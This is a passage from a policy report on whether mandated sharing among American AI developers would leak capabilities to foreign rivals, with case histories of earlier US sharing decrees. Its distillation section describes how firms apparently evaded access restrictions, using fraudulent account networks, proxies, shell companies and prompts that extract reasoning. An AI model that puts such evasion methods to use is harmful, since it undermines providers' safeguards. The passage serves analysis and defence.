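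In this calculation, both countries have calmed their domestic races, so neither gains an advantage from the extra effort. The interstate race is no more decisive than before, but it takes up twice as much of each company's time. Premise 4 could therefore be true as stated while the interstate race became more intense.

Münster calls this a reversed group cohesion effect. In the better-known group cohesion effect, members of a group fight each other less when conflict with outsiders becomes more decisive or more is at stake. Münster notes that the evidence for the reversed effect is much more doubtful.

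The result also depends on players having a fixed amount of time. When Münster gives them unlimited resources and a prize of constant size, how decisive the contest at home is no longer affects how hard they fight abroad. An AI company's researchers and chips are limited in the short run, as time is in the model. Its money isn't fixed in the same way, because it can return what it saves to shareholders or borrow less.

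Münster's model also treats effort against domestic rivals as separate from effort against foreign ones. That fits activities such as hiring away a competitor's staff or lobbying against it in Washington, but not capability research, which helps against both. The model therefore omits the possibility that a calmer race at home weakens companies against foreign rivals, which is the effect described above that reduced A's chance to 34%.

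The order of the two fights also matters. In Münster's model they happen at once. Münster contrasts this with work by Karl Wärneryd, in which groups compete first and members then fight over what their group has won. Members in Wärneryd's model spend less on the fight between groups because they expect to waste some of the winnings fighting each other. A less decisive fight at home would waste less. With three firms and Tullock's formula, the domestic fight uses up two thirds of the winnings at r = 1 but only a sixth at r = 0.25. Lowering r from 1 to 0.25 would therefore make victory abroad worth two and a half times as much to the firms, giving them a reason to spend more on it even without a limited budget.

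The realistic order depends on what the companies are competing for. They already compete for customers at home and abroad at the same time. Wärneryd's version would be closer to a race in which one country reaches a single breakthrough first and its companies then fight over the profits.

### Research policy against a foreign competitor

In 1983, Barbara Spencer and James Brander studied whether a government should encourage research by companies that face foreign competition. In their model, a home firm and a foreign firm first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Each does more research than would minimise its total costs, because lower production costs lead the other firm to produce less. Spencer and Brander concluded that a government able to subsidise exports should tax research to prevent this waste. If it can't subsidise exports, there is a case for subsidising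 research instead.

This result supports part of the argument for a mandate, since it shows that a country can benefit when its firms do less research, even while they compete with foreign firms. But in the model, the government makes up for the reduced research by supporting exports. A sharing mandate that slowed AI developers would not include such support unless the government added it.

*R&D spillovers and the case for industrial policy in an open economy* (Leahy and Neary, 1999) extends the model by letting research leak abroad. Leakage strengthens the foreign firm and reduces the home firm's profits, which is a reason to tax research at home. Yet the foreign firm may respond by doing more research itself, some of which leaks back to the home firm. This spillback effect, as Leahy and Neary call it, can justify a research subsidy even for a government that cares only about its own firms'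 profits.

The home firm does too much research when little of it leaks, because it wants to put pressure on its rival, and too little when a lot leaks, because it expects the rival to benefit. In the simplest version of the model, with linear demand and equally efficient firms, the switch happens at a leakage rate of one half. If leakage is high and research is very productive, the best policy can be a subsidy.

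The break-even leakage rate in the example above is also one half, but only by coincidence. A mandate that pushed leakage that high would give developers another reason to cut research spending, beyond what they already lose to domestic competitors. A subsidy covering half of their research costs might then not restore their spending to 50. But the interstate model has leakage running only from A to B. If B's findings also reached A, a leak would set A back less than the break-even formula implies.

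Leahy and Neary cite estimates of 50% to 95% for research spillovers between countries within the same industry. Those estimates are not about AI, but they suggest that a starting rate of 0.2 may be optimistic.

The conclusions about taxes and subsidies assume that firms compete by choosing quantities, and many would probably be reversed if firms competed on price. They also leave out retaliation by the foreign government and any value a government places on safety or military strength. In Leahy and Neary's model, domestic spillovers run between firms in different industries, such as a chip maker and a car maker. OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing products, so the findings about leakage abroad are more useful here than those about sharing at home.

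### How risky the interstate race becomes

States have more at stake than profits. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to adopt a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Each state can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model, so raising R would have a downside even for the country that expected to win.

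A sharing mandate might also reveal more about a country's progress to foreign governments. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but sacrifice safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race in which everyone's capability is public is less risky than one in which each state knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. The openness that comes with sharing could therefore reduce the danger if decisiveness, R, is low and increase it if R is high. So R matters for safety even though it does not affect break-even leakage.

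*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a related result for two states that can either race or pause. Fewer situations favour a pause when technological uncertainty is low, because a confident front-runner sees less reason to stop. When the two states are almost equal in capability, both may race even if each expects the race to end in catastrophe, as long as each fears the other's victory more. If pooling labs reduced uncertainty, fewer situations would favour a pause. But the model's uncertainty is about what it would take to build superintelligence, and averaging out a few labs' luck might hardly reduce it.

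In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the gap between the states also affects when they use a new technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. This does not hold for highly adversarial states, and it is debatable which description fits the United States and China.

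In the interstate example, B has 80% of A's capability both before the mandate and at break-even leakage. If catching up means closing the relative gap, a mandate with break-even leakage would not bring B any closer to using a dangerous system. Leakage above break-even would narrow the gap. If A's firms cut their spending to 25 each, B would move ahead, 70 to 50, without any extra leakage.

A leading country can also use its knowledge to bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study pacts in which the leader shares some discoveries and the lagging state promises in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. If discoveries shared under a domestic mandate leaked, B would get them without making that promise.

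## How shared AI capabilities reach foreign rivals

So far this report has used a single invented number for the leakage rate, but capabilities leak through several channels. A foreign rival can steal model weights, train its own model on a better model's answers, hire people who know a company's methods, or download whatever the company publishes. It can also rent chips abroad and do the research itself. A sharing mandate would increase leakage through some of these channels much more than others.

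### Stolen weights

Model weights are computer files, so the owner may not notice when a thief copies them. The thief still needs enough chips to run the model, and the copy will soon be out of date unless the thief can improve it.

A mandate to hand over weights would give thieves more places to look. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing the weights in any year, and that what happens to one holder has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one of n holders loses them is then

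1 − 0.95^n

The chance of at least one theft is 5% with one holder, about 19% with four and about 40% with ten. Suppose a theft raises the leakage rate in the earlier two-country example from 0.2 to 1. Going from one holder to four would then add about 0.11 to the average leakage rate. Going from one to ten would add about 0.28, just under the 0.3 increase at which country A would break even.

The risks are unlikely to be independent, because AI companies use much the same chips, software and cloud providers, and one flaw could expose several of them. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that works on every holder, and the rest of each holder's 5% risk is independent. The yearly chance of at least one successful attack is then about 13% with four holders and about 28% with ten. If every successful attack worked on every holder, ten holders would be no riskier than one. But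 a company that holds its rivals' best work as well as its own is a more tempting target, so the 5% might rise.

Security differs between companies too. If three companies each have a 1% risk of a breach and a fourth has a 20% risk, the total risk is about 22%. Making the first three perfectly secure would lower it only to 20%, while bringing the fourth up to their standard would lower it to about 4%. Attackers can also choose their targets. A mandate would give the country's best model to companies whose poor security now mostly endangers their own models, which may not be very good.

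In its advice on the AI Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (IFP) argued that even leading developers spend too little on security because they are racing each other, and one that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind. AI Futures Project also judges that American companies are far from secure against a determined state. Both are informed opinions rather than audits of particular companies.

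If a mandate eased competition among domestic companies, they would lose less by spending on security. But each would also have less reason to guard secrets its competitors already knew. It would pay the whole cost of protecting them, while much of the damage from a theft would fall on the company that made the discovery and on the country.

### Distillation through ordinary access

Developers can distill a stronger model without breaking into any systems, by asking it a large number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Answers that include the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, because the new model can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

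Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax of data copying, distillation attacks*, Chinese developers get around this through resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The Chinese company MiniMax was distilling an older Claude model when Anthropic released a new one, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

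In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers. The figures below come from two news accounts of the September report, Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

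| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | An instruction in every request that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | Forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Forwarding requests from users of coding tools |
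| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June to July | over 3.4 million | Rotating 273 fraudulent accounts |
| Xiaomi | March to April | over 400,000 | Replaying conversations with its own model |

Anthropic also said that SenseTime had bought records of Claude conversations from data suppliers and that MiniMax had run a network of proxies through a shell company. It gave no totals for either.

Some of the growth since February may reflect better detection. The totals also count exchanges and don't measure how much a model learned from them. Moonshot passed some of Claude's answers directly to customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, so part of the traffic may have been used to save computing power.

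Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. In a June letter, it told two senators about a campaign by Alibaba and, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, asked Congress to penalise the Chinese developers responsible. China's foreign ministry has called American accusations of this kind groundless. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to kick away the ladder. Distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that developers legitimately distil their own models, but it objects to fraudulent accounts and copying by competitors.

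The American government makes a stronger claim. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies accuse them of copying models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. Its list of models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September of that year. The advisory also says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a far more advanced model, but Anthropic's report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of that class, apparently an abandoned attempt by Zhipu. It is therefore unclear how much distillers have obtained from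 the best models.

Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that the distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far. The advisory and Chan agree that distillation happens on a large scale but differ on how much it contributed to China's progress, and counting exchanges can't resolve that disagreement.

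Developers may be able to close much of this channel. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut to a campaign of Alibaba's size would have left about 15 million exchanges, almost as many as in the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February combined. A 99% cut would have left 1.5 million. Distillers will also look for ways around the new defences.

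A mandate to provide model access could weaken such defences. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of distillation that the agencies tell companies to look for, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A domestic competitor making full use of its legal access could look the same. The agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers less detailed answers or sending their requests to a weaker model. A developer with a duty to share presumably couldn't do this to a domestic competitor, so a foreign distiller who got into that competitor's account would receive the best answers available.

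If the mandate covered weights or training methods, several companies might soon sell equally capable models. The agencies say that Chinese developers already spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. With four equally good models available, a distiller could send each a quarter of its questions, or send most of them to the provider with the weakest defences. Infobae reports that Zhipu first targeted Anthropic's Fable, found it too well defended and moved to the older, less capable Opus 4.6. Under a mandate, a distiller in that position might find a less well defended model that was just as capable.

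Distillers can only copy models that outsiders can query, so a developer can stop them completely by withdrawing a model. Huang and Li reported in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that the White House had banned foreign access to Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic responded by cutting off every user, though the government later moved to readmit some. If four companies had been offering a model with the same abilities, all four would have had to cut off their users.

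### People who know the methods

Much of what an AI company knows is in its employees' heads, including which experiments failed and why. Foreign companies can hire these employees, some of whom take documents with them. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was involved with two Chinese technology companies. His case shows how much one employee can take, but not how often such theft happens or how much it helps a rival.

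A mandate to disclose training methods would multiply the number of people foreign rivals could hire to learn them. If 200 people at one company understood a method, and three competitors each needed 200 more to use it, 800 people would understand it. Written instructions often leave out what practitioners take for granted, so the law might also have to require the inventors to help their competitors, which would spread the knowledge further.

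Sharing could reduce hiring between domestic companies, since they would no longer need to recruit a competitor's employee to learn a secret. A foreign company would still gain at least as much from recruiting, and could now learn the secret from an employee of any of the four domestic companies.

China already has many AI researchers who can build on a hint. According to Chan, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at top AI conferences in 2022. For them, learning that an approach works may be nearly as useful as getting the full instructions. If developers had to disclose research results, a good deal could leak through such hints even if every recipient kept its documents secure.

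### Publication and open weights

When a company publishes its weights or methods, foreign rivals can obtain them legally, for free, and on the same day as everyone else. A mandate to publish would therefore not keep the benefit at home. The AI Futures Project faces this problem in its proposal for published safety research. Companies might leave their production code out of the experiments because it would leak, which would make the research less useful. The proposal would let them withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, and auditors could approve other exceptions.

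Sharing only with named domestic competitors avoids this, provided that none of them publishes what it receives. A company that is behind in AI and earns its money from other products might benefit from giving away what its rivals sell. A mandate would need to forbid recipients from publishing what they receive, and to address the case where a recipient builds shared methods into its own model and then releases the weights.

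China's recent experience is the closest real example of sharing among domestic AI developers, although the companies shared voluntarily and anyone in the world could use the results. Many leading Chinese developers release their weights with detailed technical reports, so they can build on each other's work without buying or stealing it. Chan describes how DeepSeek devised sparse attention, a method that reduces the computation and memory a model needs, and how other Chinese companies such as Z.ai adopted it.

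American companies could do so too. Chan mentions that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models. Huang and Li report that DoorDash, the delivery company, sends its hardest tasks to Anthropic's Fable and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. At Vercel, whose platform gives developers access to many models, DeepSeek's share of AI use rose from 1% in April 2026 to 23% in June, while its share of spending stayed in the low single digits. Western AI developers also adopted Chinese techniques for using computing power more efficiently.

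China's sharing at home also made companies in the United States, its main rival, more productive at little cost to them. This probably did only modest damage to China's position, because American developers already had better models. Chinese companies also gained users and influence abroad that they might not have won by charging high prices. A country in the lead would have more to lose from such openness, because it would give its rivals capabilities they lacked.

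According to Huang and Li, the Chinese government used to see the worldwide spread of Chinese models as a form of soft power. By July 2026, officials were worried that open releases and research papers gave away technical secrets, and that adversaries might turn some of the technology against China. The US government's treatment of Mythos had also strengthened their belief that governments need tight control over powerful models. They were in early talks about stricter reviews before release and limits on foreign access. They were also asking companies and researchers where China had gained a technological edge, which suggests that openness looks less attractive once a country has something its rivals lack.

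### Rented computing power

A foreign developer that can't buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them from a data centre in a third country. Chan lists overseas computing power, chip smuggling, distillation and more efficient models among the likely reasons Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones despite export controls. How much each contributed is unknown.

Extra computing power could matter a great deal to foreign rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites an Institute for Progress projection that, without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the United States would add 10 times as much.

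A mandate to share capabilities would leave this channel largely unchanged. A mandate to share computing power could widen it, because data centre owners would have to admit customers they might otherwise refuse, and a foreign developer could apply through a domestic shell company. MiniMax's alleged use of a shell company to reach Claude suggests that some would try. Domestic companies would also lose the computing time that these customers used.

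Even so, compute sharing exposes much less know-how than capability sharing, because it need not reveal any method. If the owner of the chips discovers that a tenant is working for a foreign company, it can end the lease. The tenant keeps what it has already trained, but it can't copy the chips for others. A stolen training method, by contrast, remains useful to everyone who has learned it.

When developers share compute, the tenant bears most of the risk to know-how because its weights and code are on somebody else's machines. Confidential computing is meant to reduce this risk by encrypting data while a chip is working on it, so that the machine's owner cannot read it. IFP reported in its 2025 advice that the latest Nvidia chips offered this protection for a single rack of servers, but not yet reliably for the large clusters that train frontier models. Until the protection is reliable at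 that scale, a tenant would have to trust its competitor's security as well as its own.

### Leakage and independent invention

The gap between Chinese and American models is some evidence of how much leaks, but it can also narrow because the country behind makes its own discoveries. In April 2026, Chan put China's best models several months or more behind the American frontier. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the gap at about 4 to 8 months. The most capable American models are mostly closed and the leading Chinese ones mostly open, so the best open-weight models are probably about as far behind. A company in any country can therefore download a model perhaps half a year behind the best.

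Such estimates compare models that outsiders can test. American developers may have better ones they haven't released, which would make the true gap larger. A distilled model may also do well on tests that resemble the questions its maker sent to the original model, but less well on unfamiliar work.

Chinese developers have clearly produced innovations of their own. Besides DeepSeek's sparse attention, Chan points to a design from Moonshot that lets a model handle up to a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) at much lower cost. He adds that American researchers recognise many of these innovations as genuine. Blocking every leak would not undo them, and a mandate at home would not be responsible for them. In the two-country model they belong to y, the rival's own effort, rather than to λ.

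Another AI Futures estimate gives a rough idea of how much of China's progress depends on American work. The group thinks that if American companies halted, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American discoveries. If the gap is holding steady at 4 to 8 months, China is keeping pace with American companies, and at that pace it would close the gap in 4 to 8 months. Taking a year instead would mean that, without new American work, China would move at a third to two thirds of its present pace. American work would then account for the rest, also a third to two thirds.

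This calculation rests on two informed guesses, and China could still learn from old American models during a halt. But the result suggests that the earlier example, in which a quarter of country B's capability came from leakage, may have been too optimistic.

Astral Codex Ten estimates the American lead from computing power instead. It says America has about ten times as much as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years, and argues that clever methods have made little difference to the race because each country soon learns or steals the other's. If this is right, the gap based on computing power alone would be larger than the one AI Futures estimates. Leaks could explain the difference, but so could Chinese inventions or a wrong guess about how long a lead tenfold computing power provides. Astral Codex Ten rejects Chinese inventions as the explanation, saying that Chinese models are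 no more efficient than American ones. Chan gives efficiency a larger role.

### If rivals will soon have it anyway

Fast leakage weakens the objection to a mandate. If China obtains most American advances within months, letting other American companies have them sooner adds little to what China will get. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that how much publishing all AI research would hurt the United States depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. If the leakage rate in the earlier example were already 0.7, a mandate could raise it by at most 0.3, which would not be enough to push A past break-even as long as A's companies kept spending.

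The argument works best for models already on sale. Distillers can get access to those within a day, and open-weight models match them some months later. It works less well for training methods and unreleased models, which outsiders can't query and which domestic competitors would most want from a mandate. Evidence that released models leak quickly is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to secrets a company now keeps to itself.

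A lead of a few months might also matter far more in future than it does today. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a developer with better systems will improve them faster. If those systems made research four times as fast, a six-month lead would give the leader time for two years of work at today's speed before its rival had the same systems. The AI Futures Project assumes that, at full speed, 18 months would pass between AI that can do all of a company's coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. On that assumption, a lead of 4 to 8 months would cover between about a fifth and nearly half of that period.

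Leaks would become more harmful as AI became more useful for research. A thief who took the weights of an automated researcher could use it to help develop the next model, although the thief's chips would limit how many copies could run. Even if a country could safely share year-old chatbots among its companies, it might have good reason not to share an automated researcher.

The AI Futures Project warns that even if American companies build superhuman AI first, China might get it right afterwards, given current security. It argues that slowing American developers would also slow China, because China would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. If companies improved their security during the slowdown, the United States might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

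If a mandate slowed the domestic race so much that American progress fell to half its present speed, Chinese progress would fall by between a sixth and a third, by the rough calculation above. The American lead would therefore still shrink. Better security could protect more of that lead, but a mandate would make security harder to improve, because every recipient would have to improve its own.

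## What earlier sharing mandates did for foreign competitors

The United States has several times required or persuaded companies to share technology, usually to end a monopoly or to win a war. Four cases from the 1940s and 1950s bear on premise 3, that a state can keep the benefits of sharing from foreign rivals. Two are consent decrees, court orders that a company accepts to settle an antitrust case.

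| Case | What companies had to share | With whom | Terms | What foreigners obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell decree, 1956 | All existing patents | American companies | Free | Several had already bought transistor licences |
| RCA decree, 1958 | About 12,000 American patents, and the know-how to use them | Anyone who applied | Mostly free, know-how at cost | The same American patents free, and paid licences in their own countries |
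| Synthetic rubber, 1940s | Patents and trade secrets | Members of a government programme | Pooled through a government company | Probably little, since Germany already had the technology |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Secret data that the government controlled | Cleared staff of contractors | No disclosure to others | Legally nothing at first, even for Britain |

### The Bell System's patents

AT&T ran most of the American telephone network, known as the Bell System. In 1949 the government accused it of shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. The 1956 decree that settled the case made Bell license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones. According to Robert Atkinson's essay for the think tank American Compass, the free licences were for American companies, Bell could charge a reasonable royalty on new patents, and AT&T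 had to stay within regulated telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, examined whether other companies invented more as a result. They matched Bell's patents with similar ones owned by others and compared how much later invention built on each group. After 1956, inventors began to build more on Bell's patents than on the others, and the increase lasted. Changes in the economy or in science should have affected both groups alike, so the decree is the likely reason. An earlier version of the study put the increase at 17% and found that young and small companies accounted for most of it.

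But the increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell had no business to defend in those other markets, because the decree kept it out of them. In telecommunications, Bell still ran the network and made its own equipment, so a rival manufacturer had hardly anyone to sell to, even though it could use Bell's patents for free.

This counts against premise 1, because a sharing mandate for AI would mostly benefit direct competitors of the companies that had to share. AI developers don't depend on one dominant customer as telephone manufacturers did. Still, a small developer that got Google's training methods for free would lack Google's data centres and billions of users, so it might be no more of a threat than before.

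### The transistor

Atkinson argues that the decree also gave Japanese and European companies the transistor, which Bell's laboratories had invented in 1947. He says this is how Sony got the technology it used to destroy the American consumer electronics industry. The dates don't fit, because Bell had been licensing the transistor to foreign companies for years before the decree.

At first Bell shared the transistor only at home. In September 1951 it explained the technology to representatives of American companies, universities and the armed forces. The material was restricted, and all the participants were American citizens or had military clearance, according to *1951 Transistor Symposium*, a page from SMECC, an Arizona technology museum.

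Bell held a second symposium in April 1952, for companies that had paid $25,000 for a patent licence. It lasted nine days and included a tour of a transistor factory, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. There were 26 domestic and 14 foreign licensees, according to Bell's own history, quoted in the electronics magazine EEJournal. So within seven months of holding a meeting for citizens and cleared visitors, Bell was teaching a group of companies, more than a third of which were foreign.

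The Computer History Museum includes Sony among the participants, but an attendance list from AT&T's archives, which EEJournal reproduces, names 12 foreign companies, including Siemens, Philips and Ericsson, and none are Japanese. The list is two short of Bell's own count of foreign licensees, so it may be incomplete. However, Sony's founders learned only in 1952 that licences were for sale, and one of them, Akio Morita, travelled to New York about a licence in 1953, as EBSCO's *Morita Licenses Transistor Technology* recounts, three years before the decree.

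The antitrust case may still have had some influence. PBS reports that Mervin Kelly, the head of Bell's laboratories, wanted to show while the suit was pending that Bell shared its inventions willingly. He also expected other laboratories to improve the transistor, which would benefit AT&T. Neither the political nor the commercial reason for sharing required Bell to exclude foreigners.

A licence didn't make a foreign company competitive straight away. Philips saw the transistor's importance as soon as Bell's scientists published their work, but Burgess (2009), in a history of the company's early transistors, finds that it lacked both the technology and the organisation to develop one quickly. Philips made its first transistor about four years after Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, brought one out in 1949. That was about a year after Philips attended Bell's symposium, so the hands-on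 teaching may have helped, though Philips had been working on the problem throughout.

### RCA and Japanese television

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) owned, or had the right to license, about 12,000 American patents on radio and television, and almost every manufacturer in the industry paid to use them. The Justice Department sued RCA in 1954. In October 1958 the company accepted a decree, which the trade newsletter Television Digest (1958) printed in full.

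RCA had to license most of its existing American patents free to anyone who applied. It had to put about 100 colour television patents into a pool that was free to any manufacturer that contributed its own colour patents or had none. It could charge a reasonable royalty on patents issued in the following ten years. During those years it also had to give licensees the technical information they needed to use its patents, at roughly cost.

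The decree affected RCA's foreign patents much less. American manufacturers could export their sets without infringing those patents, and their foreign subsidiaries could get licences. But a Japanese company that wanted to make televisions for the Japanese market still had to reach its own agreement with RCA.

Critics of the decree say that by ending RCA's patent income at home, it pushed the company to sell its technology to Japan. Atkinson cites RCA as an example of damage from antitrust enforcement. According to the jacket of Sobel's *RCA* (1986), the company's Japanese licences harmed both RCA and the rest of the American industry.

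Losing royalties at home doesn't by itself make a foreign licence more profitable, since RCA would have wanted the Japanese money anyway. The critics have to make a further assumption, perhaps that RCA had been protecting the American manufacturers whose royalties it depended on, or that it needed new funding for its research.

The timing also weakens the claim. RCA's royalties had exceeded $20 million a year, but Television Digest reports that they fell to almost nothing in 1957, a year before the decree. RCA had settled a dispute with Zenith, a rival manufacturer, and then stopped charging its other licensees for black-and-white television. Several licensees told the newsletter that the decree made little immediate difference to them.

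The decree may still have helped Japanese competitors. The 1957 agreements lasted only five years and did not cover colour, whereas the decree made RCA's existing patents free until they expired and opened most of its colour patents. Colour royalties were tiny in 1958 because hardly anyone except RCA made colour sets. If RCA could have collected these royalties from the whole American industry in the 1960s, it might have had more reason to keep its colour technology from Japanese exporters.

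RCA had already been licensing abroad since soon after the war, starting with radio. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Japanese Television History* recalls that RCA preferred this to managing foreign subsidiaries, probably because it was investing so much in television and computers. Its Tokyo laboratory also helped licensees with black-and-white and later colour television.

*The Destruction of the American Television Industry*, a blog post by kwharbaugh (2005), argues instead that American companies could make money in Japan only by licensing, because Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted their television technology and kept the market closed. General Electric and Westinghouse also sold licences, although the decree did not bind them. If that is right, RCA would probably have sold its technology to Japan even without the decree. But a mailing list and a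 blog are weak evidence, and no one can observe what RCA would have done without the decree.

The decree may have helped Japanese manufacturers more through two other provisions. Applicants for free American patents did not have to be American, so a Japanese exporter could apply for the same licence as Zenith. The decree also barred RCA from requiring patent licensees to limit their exports. Television Digest reported that an indictment earlier in 1958 had accused RCA and foreign companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's home markets. RCA did not contest the charges. If they were true, the decree removed an obstacle that had kept foreign competitors out of the United States.

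Judges and competition lawyers would generally welcome that result. A government that ordered AI companies to share because it feared a foreign rival would want the opposite, and its law would have to include the kind of export restrictions that the RCA decree prohibited.

The financial argument could also apply to AI, whether or not it explains what RCA did. Suppose a foreign licence would earn a developer $5 billion, but the buyer would use the technology to take $8 billion of the developer's profits at home. The developer would refuse to sell. If a mandate had already handed those profits to domestic competitors, the developer would no longer have them to lose, and would sell for the $5 billion. Making the domestic competitors pay royalties would give the developer income at home to protect, though a ban on selling shared technology abroad would be simpler.

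### Synthetic rubber

The Bell and RCA decrees were mostly about patents. American companies shared more of their secrets in the wartime rubber programme, after Japan had cut the country off from most of the world's natural rubber. Standard Oil and four tyre manufacturers (Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber) signed an agreement that made their patents and processes available to the Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation. According to PSLC, an educational website about polymers, this was the first time so many American companies had agreed to share trade secrets.

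Universities and government laboratories joined the synthetic rubber project starting in 1942. It lasted until 1953 and left 8,000 technical reports, according to *The Synthetic Rubber Project*, a short history from the Library of Congress.

The programme provides little evidence about whether a country can keep shared technology from its enemies, because the main enemy had invented the technology. The American plants made a version of Buna S, a rubber invented by the German chemical company IG Farben. Even if German spies had read all 8,000 reports, Germany would have learned mostly about improvements to its own product.

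The earlier transfer from Germany to the United States is more instructive. Standard Oil and IG Farben set up a joint company in 1930 to hold patents on shared projects. The partner that made an invention owned five eighths of it, and the other owned three eighths. When war broke out in Europe in 1939, the partners divided the patents, and Standard Oil got the rights for the United States, Britain and France. PSLC says that German rubber technology reached America through this partnership. But according to an IG Farben document in the Mazal Library's copy of the Nuremberg trial records, the Americans received a share of the patents but no technical information.

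IG Farben had an obvious reason to deny helping Germany's enemies, but it also argued sensibly in its document that a country at war will not stop producing something because an enemy holds the patent. Patents can keep foreign competitors out of a market while both governments respect them, but they do little to stop a state that has decided it needs the technology.

The most useful evidence on domestic sharing comes from Jochen Streb's *Some Insights from a Comparison of the German and US-American Synthetic Rubber*, which concludes that the American programme's patent-sharing agreement made companies hold back their more advanced inventions. They evidently expected to compete with one another after the war, and did not want to give away the inventions they would be competing with.

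Streb also finds that IG Farben, which sold at fixed prices, improved its efficiency more than the American companies, whose contracts covered their costs and added a profit. The rubber programme therefore had weak incentives even apart from sharing. With only two countries to compare, it is hard to be sure how much the sharing agreement contributed. But one would expect companies in that position to withhold inventions, and SEMATECH's members also kept most of their research private. If companies held back inventions during a world war, when the government was paying for the work, AI developers probably would too.

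### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act tried harder than any other law to combine access at home with secrecy abroad. It moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission and created a category of secret information called Restricted Data. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, this act and its 1954 successor were the only American statutes that set up a programme for restricting information.

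Private companies did much of the commission's work, and their staff could use Restricted Data. But each contractor had to promise in writing that no one would see it until the FBI had investigated them and the commission had approved their access. The law controlled access person by person, whereas the RCA decree had opened RCA's patents to any company that applied.

No foreign government, even an ally, had a right to the information. Britain had sent scientists and research results to the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, being cut off encouraged Britain to develop its own bomb. It tested one in 1952. The act reduced leakage, but the break-even formula leaves out Britain's response, which was to increase its own effort. A foreign government that loses access to American AI models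 might likewise spend more on building its own.

Congress soon relaxed the ban. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed some Restricted Data to go to other countries, subject to a decision by the President and notice to a congressional committee. The current law, set out in the U.S. Congress's *Policy of Commission*, still forbids exchanges with other nations unless one of its exceptions applies. Under the same law, the government should encourage the spread of scientific and technical information about atomic energy.

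Security clearances did not stop espionage either. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 was nearly a copy of it. This was before the act existed, but he had passed British security checks of the same kind that the act relied on.

The act is a weaker precedent for a sharing mandate than it looks. Most of the secrets came from a project that the government had paid for and run, so contractors who received them were not taking a competitor's private advantage. The contractors also weren't selling atomic bombs commercially. The act shows that a state can give private companies access to secrets while legally excluding every foreign country, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would give OpenAI its best training methods if the law required it.

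### How quickly rivals learn without a mandate

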